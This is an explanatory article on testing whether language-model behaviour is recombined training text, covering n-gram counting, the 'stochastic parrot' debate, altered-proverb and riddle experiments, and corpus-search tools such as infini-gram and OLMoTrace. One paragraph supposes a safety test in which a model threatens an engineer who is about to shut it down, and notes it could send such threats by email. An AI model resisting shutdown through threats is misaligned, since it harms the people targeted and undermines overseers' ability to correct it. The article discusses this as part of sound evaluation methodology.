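# Testing whether a language model's behaviour is recombined training associations

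## How language models learn from text, and the claim that they only recombine it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers build a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts well what comes next in a very large body of writing, the corpus, much of which comes from the web. Because the models learn from what people wrote, people often describe the output as "autocomplete", "pattern matching" or "stochastic parroting". These labels share the recombination claim, which is that either associations or rearranged pieces of training text explain what a model produces. An association is a statistical link learned from training text, such as one word often following or accompanying another.

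Nobody disputes the weak version of this claim, that a language model's behaviour depends on its training text, since a model that had never processed any text would output noise. People disagree about what training leaves in the model and how closely that resembles a store of phrases and counts.

### From counting phrases to predicting new ones

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Dog" is usually one token, while a rare word may take three or four. Given a sequence of tokens, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The pick usually involves chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and a tester learns rather little from trying it once.

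The oldest way of getting the probabilities is to count. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens, and an n-gram model is a table of how often each one occurs. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use the phrase "The best pet is a" as their illustration. Suppose (the counts are invented) that a corpus contains "best pet is a" 200 times, followed by "dog" 110 times, "cat" 70 times, "rabbit" 16 times and "fish" 4 times. A 5-gram model, which looks back four words, divides:

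P(dog | best pet is a) = 110 / 200 = 0.55

The same division gives 0.35 for "cat", 0.08 for "rabbit" and 0.02 for "fish". There is nothing more to the model than this.

It fails in two ways. Given the prompt "For someone allergic to fur, the best pet is a", it still gives "dog" 0.55, because the last four words are the same as before. And if the phrase "the ideal companion animal is a" never occurs in the corpus, the calculation divides zero by zero. Engineers worked around this second problem by falling back on shorter phrases, "animal is a" and then "is a", but the words that commonly follow "is a" have little to do with pets.

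A neural network has no such table. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic and ends with a score for every token in the vocabulary. The numbers that training adjusts, and that fix the arithmetic, are the weights. The intermediate results for one particular text are the internal activations. Weights stay the same from prompt to prompt; activations change. A last step turns the scores z into probabilities:

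P(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If the vocabulary contained only "dog", "cat" and "carburettor", with invented scores of 3, 2 and −4, their probabilities would be about 73%, 27% and 0.07%. The network always returns probabilities, whether or not the phrase has occurred before.

Training determines whether the answer is sensible. For each position in the corpus, the training software computes a penalty of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower that penalty. "Pet" and "companion animal" appear in similar contexts, so weights that treat the two alike predict better. After enough adjustments, "the ideal companion animal is a" produces activations close to those for "the best pet is a", and "dog" and "cat" get the highest probabilities although the corpus never contained the first phrase. The Transformer,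 the type of network behind most current language models, can also draw on thousands of earlier tokens, so "allergic to fur" earlier in the text can shift probability towards "fish".

The training task does not determine how a network performs it. Counting, with estimates to fill the gaps, may be the right description for some outputs, but not necessarily for all. Beckmann and Queloz point out that texts refer to the Golden Gate Bridge in many ways, in hundreds of languages and often without its name. A network with one internal state for all of them has an advantage in predicting text over a network that handles each wording separately, and researchers who study activations report finding such states. Beckmann and Queloz also accept that models memorise fragments word for word and pick up n-gram statistics. In their view, a single model uses all these mechanisms, so the useful question is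 which of them produced a given output.

### Training stages, and what a tester can see

Pretraining means training a model to predict the next token in a huge corpus. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. If the prompt is a question, the model may produce an answer or more questions, since web pages contain lists of questions too.

Developers then adjust the same weights in post-training. They typically train the model on example conversations and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may come from human raters (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), from another model, or from a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs code. Finally, a company builds a product around the model, adding parts such as hidden instructions,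 web search, a calculator and filters. ChatGPT is one such product, and testing it means testing the model and these additions together.

An outside tester of a closed model sees the prompt and the output, and some companies also return the probabilities of a few top-ranked tokens. Tests that use only this information are called black-box tests. The tester cannot inspect the weights, activations or training data and may not know the hidden instructions, and the company may replace the model from one week to the next. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with the hardware can read the probability of any token, record activations, alter them during computation, or train the model further. Most of these developers do not publish the training data, which is a serious gap for testing the recombination claim because testers cannot check whether a sentence was in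 the corpus. A few research groups publish both the weights and the training data.

### The argument from form and meaning

Bender and Koller (2020) made the best-known theoretical argument for the sceptical view of language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They argue that a system trained only to predict strings of text cannot learn meaning, however much text it processes.

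Bender and Koller's argument rests on their definitions of form and meaning. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which a speaker can use the expression e to evoke the communicative intent i. To understand an expression is to recover i from e. An intermediate relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning s, which stays constant across occasions of use. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window somebody should open, a bank account or an imagined world. A corpus contains only the expressions, and Bender and Koller argue that a learner could not work out the intents from these alone.

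Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to send that in response to similar-looking messages. A may well be satisfied, but Bender and Koller stress that the reply's meaning comes entirely from her interpretation of it. Later, a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what "bear" or "stick" refers to, so it can't give a useful reply.

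Their evidence from real systems concerned BERT, a 2018 Google model that had scored well on tests of reasoning about text. Niven and Kao (2019) found that BERT's good score on a test of argument comprehension depended on words that tended to appear with right answers. When they added altered examples so that those words appeared equally often with right and wrong answers, the score fell to chance. McCoy and colleagues (2019) studied a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied on the overlap of words between the two sentences, and it scored well below chance on examples designed to defeat this shortcut. These findings concern particular tests and one older model, but they show that a high score can have a cause quite different from the ability the test is meant to measure.

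Bender and Koller also named a task they thought such models could not do, a risk few sceptics take. In an appendix, they gave GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, the words "Three plus five equals" and printed five continuations. Four gave the answers seven, six, ten and five, and one contained no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict strings.

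The prediction failed within months. OpenAI presented GPT-3, a base model trained on next-token prediction, in mid-2020. It added two-digit numbers almost perfectly with no calculator when the prompt included a few worked examples.

It is less clear how much this refutes. "Three plus five equals eight" is five words long, so a 5-gram model that had counted the phrase in its corpus would complete it correctly. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence of anything deeper than recombination. But the failed prediction does weaken the step from the theory to behaviour. Bender and Koller had argued that a model without meaning would visibly fail at tasks that require relating words to a world, and arithmetic was their example of such a world. Either some meaning can be learned from form, or the task did not need meaning. They had already prepared the second answer for translation. If models trained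 only on separate texts in two languages came to translate as accurately as models trained on paired translations, that might show that accurate translation does not require understanding. A defender can always reply in this way, but each such reply reduces what the claim about meaning predicts about models' abilities.

Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained only on form. This excludes systems also trained on images paired with text, for example, or on examples labelled with the relation between two sentences. Java code on the web contains unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with its expected outputs, and they concede that a learner equipped to interpret these tests would have partial grounding. Post-training against human ratings or a program that runs code seems to go beyond form in much the same way. So their proof, if it is one, applies to base models but mostly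 not to today's chat models.

### The stochastic parrot, then and now

A year later, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) made the idea famous with the phrase in its title, where "stochastic" means governed by chance. Most of the paper is about the energy that large models consume, the biases in web text and the lack of documentation for training data. One passage defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has observed in training, guided by probabilities of how the forms combine and "without any reference to meaning".

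*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* distinguishes Transformers from n-gram models, although its definition, read alone, sounds like a description of an n-gram model. The paper notes that n-gram models usually look back five words or fewer, while Transformers use far larger windows and produce text that seems coherent over whole paragraphs. It argues that this coherence comes partly from the reader. When people read, they reconstruct what the writer believes and wants to convey, and they build a partial picture of the writer even if they know nothing about that person. They do the same with text from a model, where, the paper argues, there is no such intent to reconstruct.

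This warning is the strongest part of the case, and it does not depend on the proof about form and meaning. Bender and Koller recall that people in the 1960s became attached to ELIZA, a very simple chat program, even when they knew it was artificial. If readers automatically attribute a mind to fluent text, their impression of a mind is almost worthless as evidence, since they would have it whether or not one was there. Bender still makes this argument. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), an interview about a book she wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna, she says that models manipulate only form and that readers cannot help imagining a mind behind the result. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she adds that companies deliberately strengthen the illusion with first-person pronouns and the animated dots that show someone is typing in a messaging app.

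Vocabulary can cause similar problems among specialists. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) revive a complaint by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who argued in 1976 that a researcher who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he ought to show. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it implements understanding. This is a useful check for anyone testing the recombination claim, and it applies to "parrot" as much as to "reason".

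The argument from readers explains why people would perceive a mind in the text even if there were none. This removes one bad reason for believing in a mind, but it gives no evidence about what the network computes. Bender sometimes goes further. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, a report on a lecture, quotes her as saying that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and comparing it to a Magic 8 Ball, the toy that gives random answers. Taken literally, this is false, because language models can get nearly all two-digit sums right and a Magic 8 Ball cannot. A more defensible reading is that prediction training rewards likely text, so the output is true only where the likely text happens to be true. That reading fits base models best.

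Margaret Mitchell, who signed the 2021 paper as Shmargaret Shmitchell, published a 2026 post titled *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*. She still applies the metaphor to language models, but not to AI systems, the products built around them. She also describes the mechanism more specifically than the 2021 definition does. In her account, a model in training follows pieces of text in order and is rewarded for predicting the next piece, which is the parroting. It ends up with numerical information about the sequences in which each piece tends to occur. It reproduces smaller spans according to how probable they are as continuations, and is not built to play back documents verbatim. Mitchell says the phrase was meant to name the logical error of inferring intelligence from fluent language.

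Her distinction matters for testing because a chat product that answers a sum correctly after calling a calculator doesn't show what the language model can do alone. She also doesn't specify how long the spans are. If they were twenty words long, the claim would be bold and easy to check, but if they were single tokens, it would be true of every text.

Others doubt that the phrase fits even current language models. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) objects that next-token prediction is one stage of training, and that the phrase described models from when fine-tuning was new. But Salvaggio (2026), an artist who writes about AI, went through the 2021 passage sentence by sentence and defends most of it, arguing that training text preserves the form of people sharing thoughts but not their intent. His main objection is to the statement that a language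 model's text is not grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind, because companies use human feedback to calibrate that text to an imagined reader.

The objection from post-training is right that human ratings and checked answers give the weights information that prediction alone did not. But the model may still be recombining its training text, because post-training might mainly select among patterns that pretraining put there. Whether post-training added new patterns or mainly selected existing ones has to be determined case by case. The parrot label now covers at least seven different claims, some about mechanism and some about social standing. An output that looks like parroting could come from copying, word statistics, a filled-in template or something more like a concept.

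### What depends on the answer

A customer-service model might refuse to give out a customer's address in every test its developer runs. The refusals may depend on wording that resembles the post-training examples, in which case a request in Welsh or inside a spreadsheet could succeed. They may instead depend on an internal state that represents private information and has the same effect whatever the wording, in which case the model is more likely to refuse those requests too. The model would score the same on the developer's tests in either case.

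Exam results raise the same difficulty. A model can answer a question correctly because the question and its answer were in the training data (known as contamination), because some cue gives the answer away, as with BERT, or because it applies a procedure that also works on new questions. People who cite a high score usually want to conclude that the third explanation is correct, but the score alone does not establish this.

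Alarming outputs need the same care. Suppose that in a safety test a model threatens an engineer who is about to shut it down. This scene is common in science fiction, so if the prompt resembled the opening of such a story, the threat is weak evidence that the model has any lasting aim of its own. The model could still do harm, because with access to an email account it can send the threat wherever the words came from, and a real office may resemble the story as closely as the test did. The origin of the words matters for predicting which situations will bring the behaviour out again and whether removing such stories from the corpus would prevent it.

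## Stating the claim so that a test could refute it

As with the spans in Mitchell's account, the claim that an output is "just recombined training text" is testable only once it specifies how large the pieces are and what governs their combination. There are four main ways to specify these details, and they lead to different predictions.

### Four accounts

According to the copying account, a model's output is a stretch of training text, or several stretches joined. If so, a search of the corpus should find the output or long pieces of it, and the model should do badly on questions whose answers nobody has written down. A correct, specific answer to a newly written question counts against copying. Copying can't explain everything a model does, because a model is too small to contain all its training text. The neurobiologist Gilestro notes in *The Mimicry Trap* that the open-weight model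 Llama 3.1 70B occupies roughly 140 gigabytes, while its training text occupies 4 to 15 terabytes, 30 to 100 times as much. But a model can contain particular passages, including exam questions, so copying remains a possible explanation for any single output.

According to the word-statistics account, the output follows from counts of words and short sequences, and from how similarly words are used. The similarity lets counts for "pet" help with "companion animal". The account predicts errors wherever the common continuation is wrong. It also predicts nearly the same answer to two prompts that contain the same words and end in the same way, even if they describe opposite situations. If the model's answers to such prompts reliably differ, that counts against the account. The tester has to fix the sequence length and similarity measure beforehand, since otherwise a defender can keep adjusting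 them until they fit the results.

On the template account, the model takes a pattern or procedure that occurs in many training texts and fills it with new contents, as people do when they write a letter of complaint or add a column of figures. New names and numbers should therefore cause no trouble, and the typical error should be applying a familiar procedure to a problem that only looks like the usual one. The account loses support if the model keeps succeeding as the wording and layout become increasingly uncommon.

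The concept account says that the output depends on an internal state that represents a thing, property or relation and plays the same role across different wordings. It predicts that the model will behave the same way when the tester rephrases or translates the request. A sharp drop in the behaviour when only the wording changes counts against the account. In an open-weight model, the tester can also alter the supposed state, and it counts against the account if the answers stay the same.

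These accounts form a scale without sharp borders. A copied sentence with one name replaced is a template with one slot, and a template that works in any wording and with any contents is hard to tell from a concept of a relation. One model may also fit different accounts on different tasks, reciting a prayer from memory, writing a cover letter from a template and translating an unusual sentence using something like concepts. A model's position on the scale can also change during training. Beckmann and Queloz describe networks that for a long time seemed only to memorise their examples and then, rather suddenly, began to solve new ones.

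All four accounts predict that a model will answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, so that answer gives no reason to prefer one of them. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, recall that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, called a correct output a "sufficiency proof", because it shows only that a system can produce the right answer. In principle, no number of correct answers can settle the matter, because a machine could look up every reply in a huge table, as the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. Gilestro's comparison of sizes makes such a table implausible for a real model, but a table covering one well-known exam is plausible. A useful test case is therefore one where the accounts predict different answers.

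### A proverb with the wrong ending

An altered proverb can provide such a case, because its familiar ending conflicts with the one the prompt calls for. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models may do worse than smaller ones, includes an example called Memo Trap. The prompt asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow". The tester then compares two endings, "heavy" and "fonder". But "heavy" already appears in the prompt, so a model could choose it just by repeating recent words. A safer prompt would describe a situation that calls for the word without including it.

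Take "When the cat's away, the mice will play", and put one of two sentences in front of it:

- Guard version: "On this farm the cat protects the mice from the owl. When the cat's away, the mice will"
- Hunter version: "On this farm the owl protects the mice from the cat. When the cat's away, the mice will"

The sensible ending is "hide" or a similar word in the guard version, and "play" in the hunter version. The two prompts contain the same words in a different order, and both end with the same seven words. A sequence long enough to include the difference would be far too rare for anyone to have useful counts of it.

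Before using the pair, the tester should check that the model knows the proverb by giving it the opening alone. *Are Multilingual LLMs Culturally-Diverse Reasoners?* (2023) explains that a model that completes "no pain, no" with "gain" has probably memorised the proverb, because someone who had never heard it could reasonably end it with "medication". The tester should also ask for a single word followed by a full stop, because *Inverse Scaling* notes that a model may begin with the memorised word and continue in a new way. For example, "play dead" would be a sensible ending to the guard version.

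A third version describes the guarding in an unusual form, replacing the first sentence with a farm log that lists whether the cat was home each night and how many mice the owl took. The tester can now write down the predictions.

| Account | Guard version | Hunter version | Farm log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | play | play | play |
| Word statistics | play, or whatever the nearby words favour | the same as in the guard version | depends on the words in the log |
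| Template: "the protector leaves, so the protected hide" | hide | play | hide, but less often |
| Template: "this proverb is altered, so avoid the usual ending" | anything but play | anything but play | anything but play |
| Concept | hide | play | hide |

The template account needs two rows because the web contains many altered proverbs, in jokes, puzzles and language-model tests. A model could have learned from them to avoid the usual ending whenever something odd comes before it. This habit would look like comprehension in the guard version, and only the hunter version would reveal it.

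With access to token probabilities, the tester can measure how far the situation moves the model even when the most likely word stays the same. Let D be the difference between the two versions in the log odds of "hide" over "play":

D = ln[P(hide | guard) / P(play | guard)] − ln[P(hide | hunter) / P(play | hunter)]

As an invented example, suppose the model gives "hide" a probability of 0.30 and "play" 0.45 in the guard version, and 0.02 and 0.80 in the hunter version. Then D = ln(0.667) − ln(0.025) ≈ 3.3, so the odds of "hide" relative to "play" are about 27 times higher when the cat is the guard. Copying and word statistics both predict a D close to zero. But "play" is the most likely word in both versions, so a tester who recorded only the most likely word would have attributed the behaviour to copying.

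Fascendini and colleagues ran a similar test with riddles on nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and on 100 people. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so Friday is just the day he arrived. The models answered 84.9% of the genuine riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones correctly, while people scored 50.5% on the genuine riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% came from treating the riddle as if it still had a trick.

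This is the typical error under the template account, and it is good evidence that familiar form strongly affects these models. Fascendini and colleagues go further and conclude that the models do not evaluate a problem's content to decide whether it needs a trick. Their figures seem to contradict this, because the models used trick reasoning on 82.7% of the genuine riddles but 49.7% of the altered ones. The two versions differ by only a few words, so if a riddle's appearance had determined the strategy, the figures should have been about equal. The content had some effect, though often too little to produce the right answer.

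### When "pattern" can mean anything

Suppose a model passes the proverb test in all three versions. A sceptic may say it is still matching patterns, because many stories have a protector who leaves and weaker creatures who then hide. That may well be true, but the sceptic could have given the same explanation whatever the model wrote. If the model had answered "play" instead of "hide", the sceptic could have said it was matching a pattern of words rather than a pattern of situations. If "pattern" can mean a regularity at any level of abstraction, the recombination claim includes the concept account as a special case. The claim then can't be wrong, and it doesn't help predict the model's next answer.

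*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) states a stronger version of the claim, that "token co-occurrence statistics, surface-level syntactic patterns, and similar symbolic patterns" ultimately explain model behaviour. A test could refute the parts about co-occurrence and syntax, but how easily it could refute the whole claim depends on what counts as "similar". The claim's defenders should settle that before anyone runs a model. For example, they might allow sequences of up to five words plus substitution of near-synonyms, and accept that a large D on many proverbs would refute the claim.

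Gilestro proposes three constraints for anyone who says that models merely imitate. The sceptic must name a measurable criterion, accept the same criterion for a human or an animal, and fix it before the results arrive. The first constraint rules out "genuine understanding" but allows a criterion such as giving the sensible ending in both versions of at least 32 out of 40 new proverbs. Gilestro accepts that contamination can be a good objection to a particular result, but he objects to using it against every result without checking.

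Holding humans and models to the same standard requires some care because a model has taken in far more text than any person. An old exam question may be new to a student but familiar to the model, so the same score may support different conclusions. A fair common standard would require the problem to be new to whoever answers it. Fascendini and colleagues discarded the answers of people who already knew a riddle, but kept the models' answers to riddles that the models had probably memorised. Their comparison of people and models on genuine riddles therefore partly reflects how familiar each was with the riddles.

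The constraints should also apply to people who favour the concept account. They can explain away any failure by saying that the model has the concept but the prompt failed to bring it out. That reply is testable only if they say which other prompt would work and then try it on new cases.

### Which versions of the parrot claim can evidence refute?

Even a precise criterion is of little use if the two sides are arguing about different claims. In *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Manheim (2026) distinguishes seven claims that people make when they call language models "stochastic parrots" and gives his verdict on each.

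Evidence bears most directly on two of the seven versions. In the "optimization-artifact" version, a model's competence is a surface pattern that collapses on problems unlike its training data. Manheim calls this version the most clearly falsifiable, and thinks evidence of internal world models and success in research mathematics have weakened or refuted it. The riddle results suggest that it may still hold for particular tasks, at least when models answer without extended reasoning. In the "frozen" version, a model can't revise its beliefs because its weights no longer change. If revising a belief means answering differently after new information in the prompt, GPT-3's behaviour had already refuted this in 2020. If it means changing the weights, the claim is true of any product with fixed weights, but that doesn't imply the product will ignore new information.

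The "Markovian" version also needs restating before a test could refute it. In a Markov chain, the probabilities of the next step depend only on the current state. Manheim takes the claim to be that a model is a table of how often tokens follow one another, and he rejects it. In the mathematical sense, though, any model with fixed weights that reads at most k tokens is a Markov chain whose state is the last k tokens. This follows from the definition and doesn't predict which sentences the model will get right. The testable claim is the word-statistics account, which says that counts determine the probabilities.

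Two other versions of the claim can become testable if their defenders define their terms. In the "unreasoning" version, models lack the kind of internal process that reasoning requires, and in the "teleological" version, they have no genuine goals. Researchers would know what to look for if a defender named the required process or described what behaviour would show a goal. A defender who instead replies to each finding that it isn't *real* reasoning or a *genuine* goal is arguing about what those words mean.

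No experiment on a model's abilities could refute the remaining two versions. The "social normative" version is that reasoning involves being answerable to other people for one's claims, and models don't have that standing. The "spiritual" version is that a mind needs consciousness, a soul or some other ingredient that computation can't supply. Manheim adds that serious critics don't hold the spiritual version. His list doesn't separately include Bender and Koller's claim that meaning requires a connection to things outside text. That claim is also partly a prediction about failures and partly a definition of meaning.

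Manheim complains that critics who lose on one version can move to another without admitting it. A defender of the parrot label can reply that accountability was always part of the argument and that better test scores don't address it. If a medical chatbot recommends the wrong dose, no result about internal concepts will determine who is responsible. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) gives this defender some support. It accepts that even very advanced models state things confidently without explicit grounding in the real world, although it argues that people should stop thinking of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, as mere parrots.

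The reply works for accountability because the defender gives up the parrot label as an explanation of outputs. A defender who does this can't also use the label to predict that a model will fail on a new kind of problem.

### Can, usually, and this time

People also draw conclusions of different strength from the same result. They may conclude that a model can do something at all, that it usually does it, or that one particular output arose in a certain way.

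A few successes are enough to show that a model can do something, if luck and leaked answers are unlikely. Suppose a tester gives a model ten new proverb pairs and counts a pair as passed only when the model gets both endings right. A program choosing at random between the two endings would pass one pair in four, and all ten about once in a million attempts. Ten passes would refute the claim that models *never* get beyond word statistics. Ten failures would be weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because it might succeed with another prompt or setting. Fascendini and colleagues collected every answer with extended reasoning switched off, so their results don't show what the same models can do with it on.

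A claim about what a model usually does needs a sample from a stated range of tasks. If the model passes 70 of 100 randomly chosen pairs, its true rate for that range is probably between about 61% and 79%. Repeating the same few items doesn't replace a wider sample. The riddle study produced 5,400 answers from only 30 pairs of riddles. Averages over models can also mislead, since overall accuracy across both kinds of riddle ranged from 58.5% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

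The origin of a particular output is the hardest thing to establish. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every genuine riddle and asked it to continue. One model reproduced as many as 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This suggests that memory caused some of the errors, but it doesn't identify which ones. To explain a single answer, a tester has to change the suspected cause, keep everything else as similar as possible, and check whether that answer becomes less likely. The suspected cause may be a phrase in the prompt, a set of training documents or an internal state, and testers don't have access to all of these in every model.

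### What each kind of access allows

Some companies keep a model's weights private but let customers fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. Fine-tuning therefore has its own row in the table. The rows describe separate kinds of access, and a tester may have several at once.

| Access | Tests available | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Matched variants, rewordings, new problems, repeated runs, asking the model to continue a known text | Whether the training data contained the test material; what the model computed |
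| Token probabilities | Comparing the familiar ending with the fitting one; checking whether probabilities follow n-gram counts from a public corpus | The same, and often the probabilities of all but a few top-ranked tokens |
| Fine-tuning | Teaching a new or reversed association, then testing whether it carries over to other wordings | Which of the original training texts mattered |
| Open corpus | Searching for the output, counting phrases, looking for contamination | Whether the model used a passage that the search finds |
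| Open weights | Recording internal states, altering them and observing the answers | Whether the training data contained the test material, if the corpus is closed |

Open weights give the most direct test of the concept account, but finding a state that becomes active at the right moment is not enough. Beckmann and Queloz describe further checks for a state that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge under many descriptions. It should respond most strongly only to that bridge, or it may represent bridges or famous landmarks in general. Altering it should also change what the model writes about the bridge. A tester who also has the corpus can attempt training-data attribution, which estimates how much particular documents contributed to a particular output. If the model is small enough, the tester can remove those documents, retrain it from scratch and compare the answers.

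## Searching the training text for the source of an output

If a model's output is copied from its training text, a search of that text should find the output or long pieces of it. A large model's corpus runs to trillions of tokens, too many to scan for every query, but with the right index a search takes seconds. If the developer hasn't published the corpus, testers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the model can continue a known text or whether its output appears in some other corpus.

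### A sorted index of every position

Infini-gram, a search engine that Jiacheng Liu and colleagues released in 2024, relies on an index called a suffix array. As Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Infini-gram mini*, a suffix is everything from one position to the end of the text, and a suffix array lists the starting positions of all suffixes in alphabetical order. Suppose the whole corpus is "the fox ate the hen and the dog ate the pie". Its eleven words give eleven suffixes:

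| Starting position | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|
| 6 | and the dog ate the pie |
| 3 | ate the hen and the dog ate the pie |
| 9 | ate the pie |
| 8 | dog ate the pie |
| 2 | fox ate the hen and the dog ate the pie |
| 5 | hen and the dog ate the pie |
| 11 | pie |
| 7 | the dog ate the pie |
| 1 | the fox ate the hen and the dog ate the pie |
| 4 | the hen and the dog ate the pie |
| 10 | the pie |

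The index stores only the numbers, because the software can look up the words in the corpus. Suffixes that begin alike are next to each other, so the software counts a phrase by finding the block of rows that start with it. "Ate the" has two rows, so it occurs twice. To find the block, the software looks at the middle of the list, checks whether the phrase comes earlier or later in alphabetical order, and repeats this with the remaining half. Searching a list of 4.6 trillion positions takes only about 42 halvings.

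The main drawback is storage, since Infini-gram's index takes up about six times as much space as the text. Xu and colleagues built a compressed version that takes up 44% as much space as the text but is slower to query. They used it to index 46 terabytes of web text, and it counts a short string in under half a second.

### From matching words to documents

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that uses infini-gram to trace the answers of OLMo, a family of models whose weights and training data the Allen Institute for AI publishes. The system works in five steps. Suppose a model trained on the toy corpus writes "the dog ate the hen".

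The system begins by finding the longest exact matches. It first looks up the whole output, "the dog ate the hen". This isn't in the index, but alphabetically it would come just before "the dog ate the pie". The longest match is always at the start of one of the two neighbouring rows, so a single lookup is enough to find "the dog ate the". Lookups starting from the second, third, fourth and fifth words give "dog ate the", "ate the hen", "the hen" and "hen". The system discards any match that lies inside a longer one, leaving "the dog ate the" and "ate the hen". It also rejects matches that run past the end of a sentence or begin or end in the middle of a word.

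These two matches cover every word of the output, but the output is still a new sentence. It is also false if the fox ate the hen, as in the corpus.

The second step keeps the distinctive matches. For each one, OLMoTrace multiplies together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data, and a low product means that the match is long, contains rare words, or both. Suppose (the figures are invented) that "the" makes up 5% of all tokens, "dog" 0.01%, "ate" 0.005% and "hen" 0.0002%. Then:

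- "the dog ate the": 0.05 × 0.0001 × 0.00005 × 0.05 = 1.25 × 10⁻¹¹
- "ate the hen": 0.00005 × 0.05 × 0.000002 = 5 × 10⁻¹²

"Ate the hen" has the lower product even though it is shorter. The number of matches kept is 5% of the output's token count, rounded up, so only "ate the hen" is kept here. The developers first tried keeping the longest matches, but this returned less relevant documents.

In the third step, the system fetches up to ten documents containing each match. In the fourth, it merges overlapping matches and combines extracts from the same document. In the last, it ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores a document by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. The query is the user's prompt together with the model's answer.

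OLMoTrace searched 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data. It took 4.46 seconds on average to find the matches and fetch the documents in a test on 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens.

In one demonstration, OLMo solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. OLMoTrace found one line of the solution, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, word for word in the post-training data. The model may have memorised the line. But anyone who does this calculation correctly in standard notation will write the same line, so a model that had learned the procedure would also produce it. OLMoTrace's developers warn users not to treat a retrieved document as a cause of the output. Influence functions are designed to estimate a document's effect on an output, but they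 need too much computation for a corpus this large.

### Measuring how much of an output is new

A list of matches describes one answer. To compare many answers, researchers usually calculate the share of n-grams that are new:

share unseen = (n-grams in the output that never occur in the corpus) / (all n-grams in the output)

All three 3-grams of "the dog ate the hen" occur in the toy corpus, so the share of new 3-grams is 0. One of its two 4-grams, "dog ate the hen", is new, so the share is 0.5. Its only 5-gram is new, so the share is 1. The same sentence can therefore count as entirely copied or entirely new, depending on n.

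In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several writing tasks to models whose training data is public, then searched that data for the n-grams in the models' answers and in answers written by people. They used n = 4, 5 and 6 because almost no shorter sequences are new and almost all longer ones are. The table gives the share of unseen n-grams on two of the tasks for OLMo-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model.

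| Text | 4-grams | 5-grams | 6-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a problem with household objects: model | 29.7% | 55.9% | 78.1% |
| The same: people | 35.9% | 60.1% | 80.3% |
| Writing a line of poetry: model | 40.2% | 70.5% | 86.6% |
| The same: people | 18.8% | 35.8% | 46.2% |

Some of the human lines may be on the web and therefore in the corpus, so the low figures for human poetry probably don't mean that poets copy more than models.

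The share of unseen n-grams limits how long copied pieces can be. Suppose an output consists entirely of copied pieces with an average length of m words. An n-gram can be unseen only if it crosses a join between two pieces, and each join affects at most n − 1 n-grams, so the unseen share in a long output is at most about (n − 1)/m. Pieces of twenty words would leave at most 5/20, or 25%, of the 6-grams unseen. In the model's answers to the household problems, 78.1% were unseen, so the pieces can't average more than about 6.4 words, which rules out twenty-word pieces as a general explanation of those answers. The same calculation gives a limit of about 6.2 words for the human answers, so on this measure the model copied little more than people did.

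Averages can hide cases of long copying. In 2021, McCoy and colleagues released RAVEN, a set of analyses for measuring how novel a model's text is. They found that short sequences were less novel in model text than in human text, while the larger structure of sentences was at least as novel. They also found that GPT-2 sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words. A tester should therefore report the longest match as well as the average.

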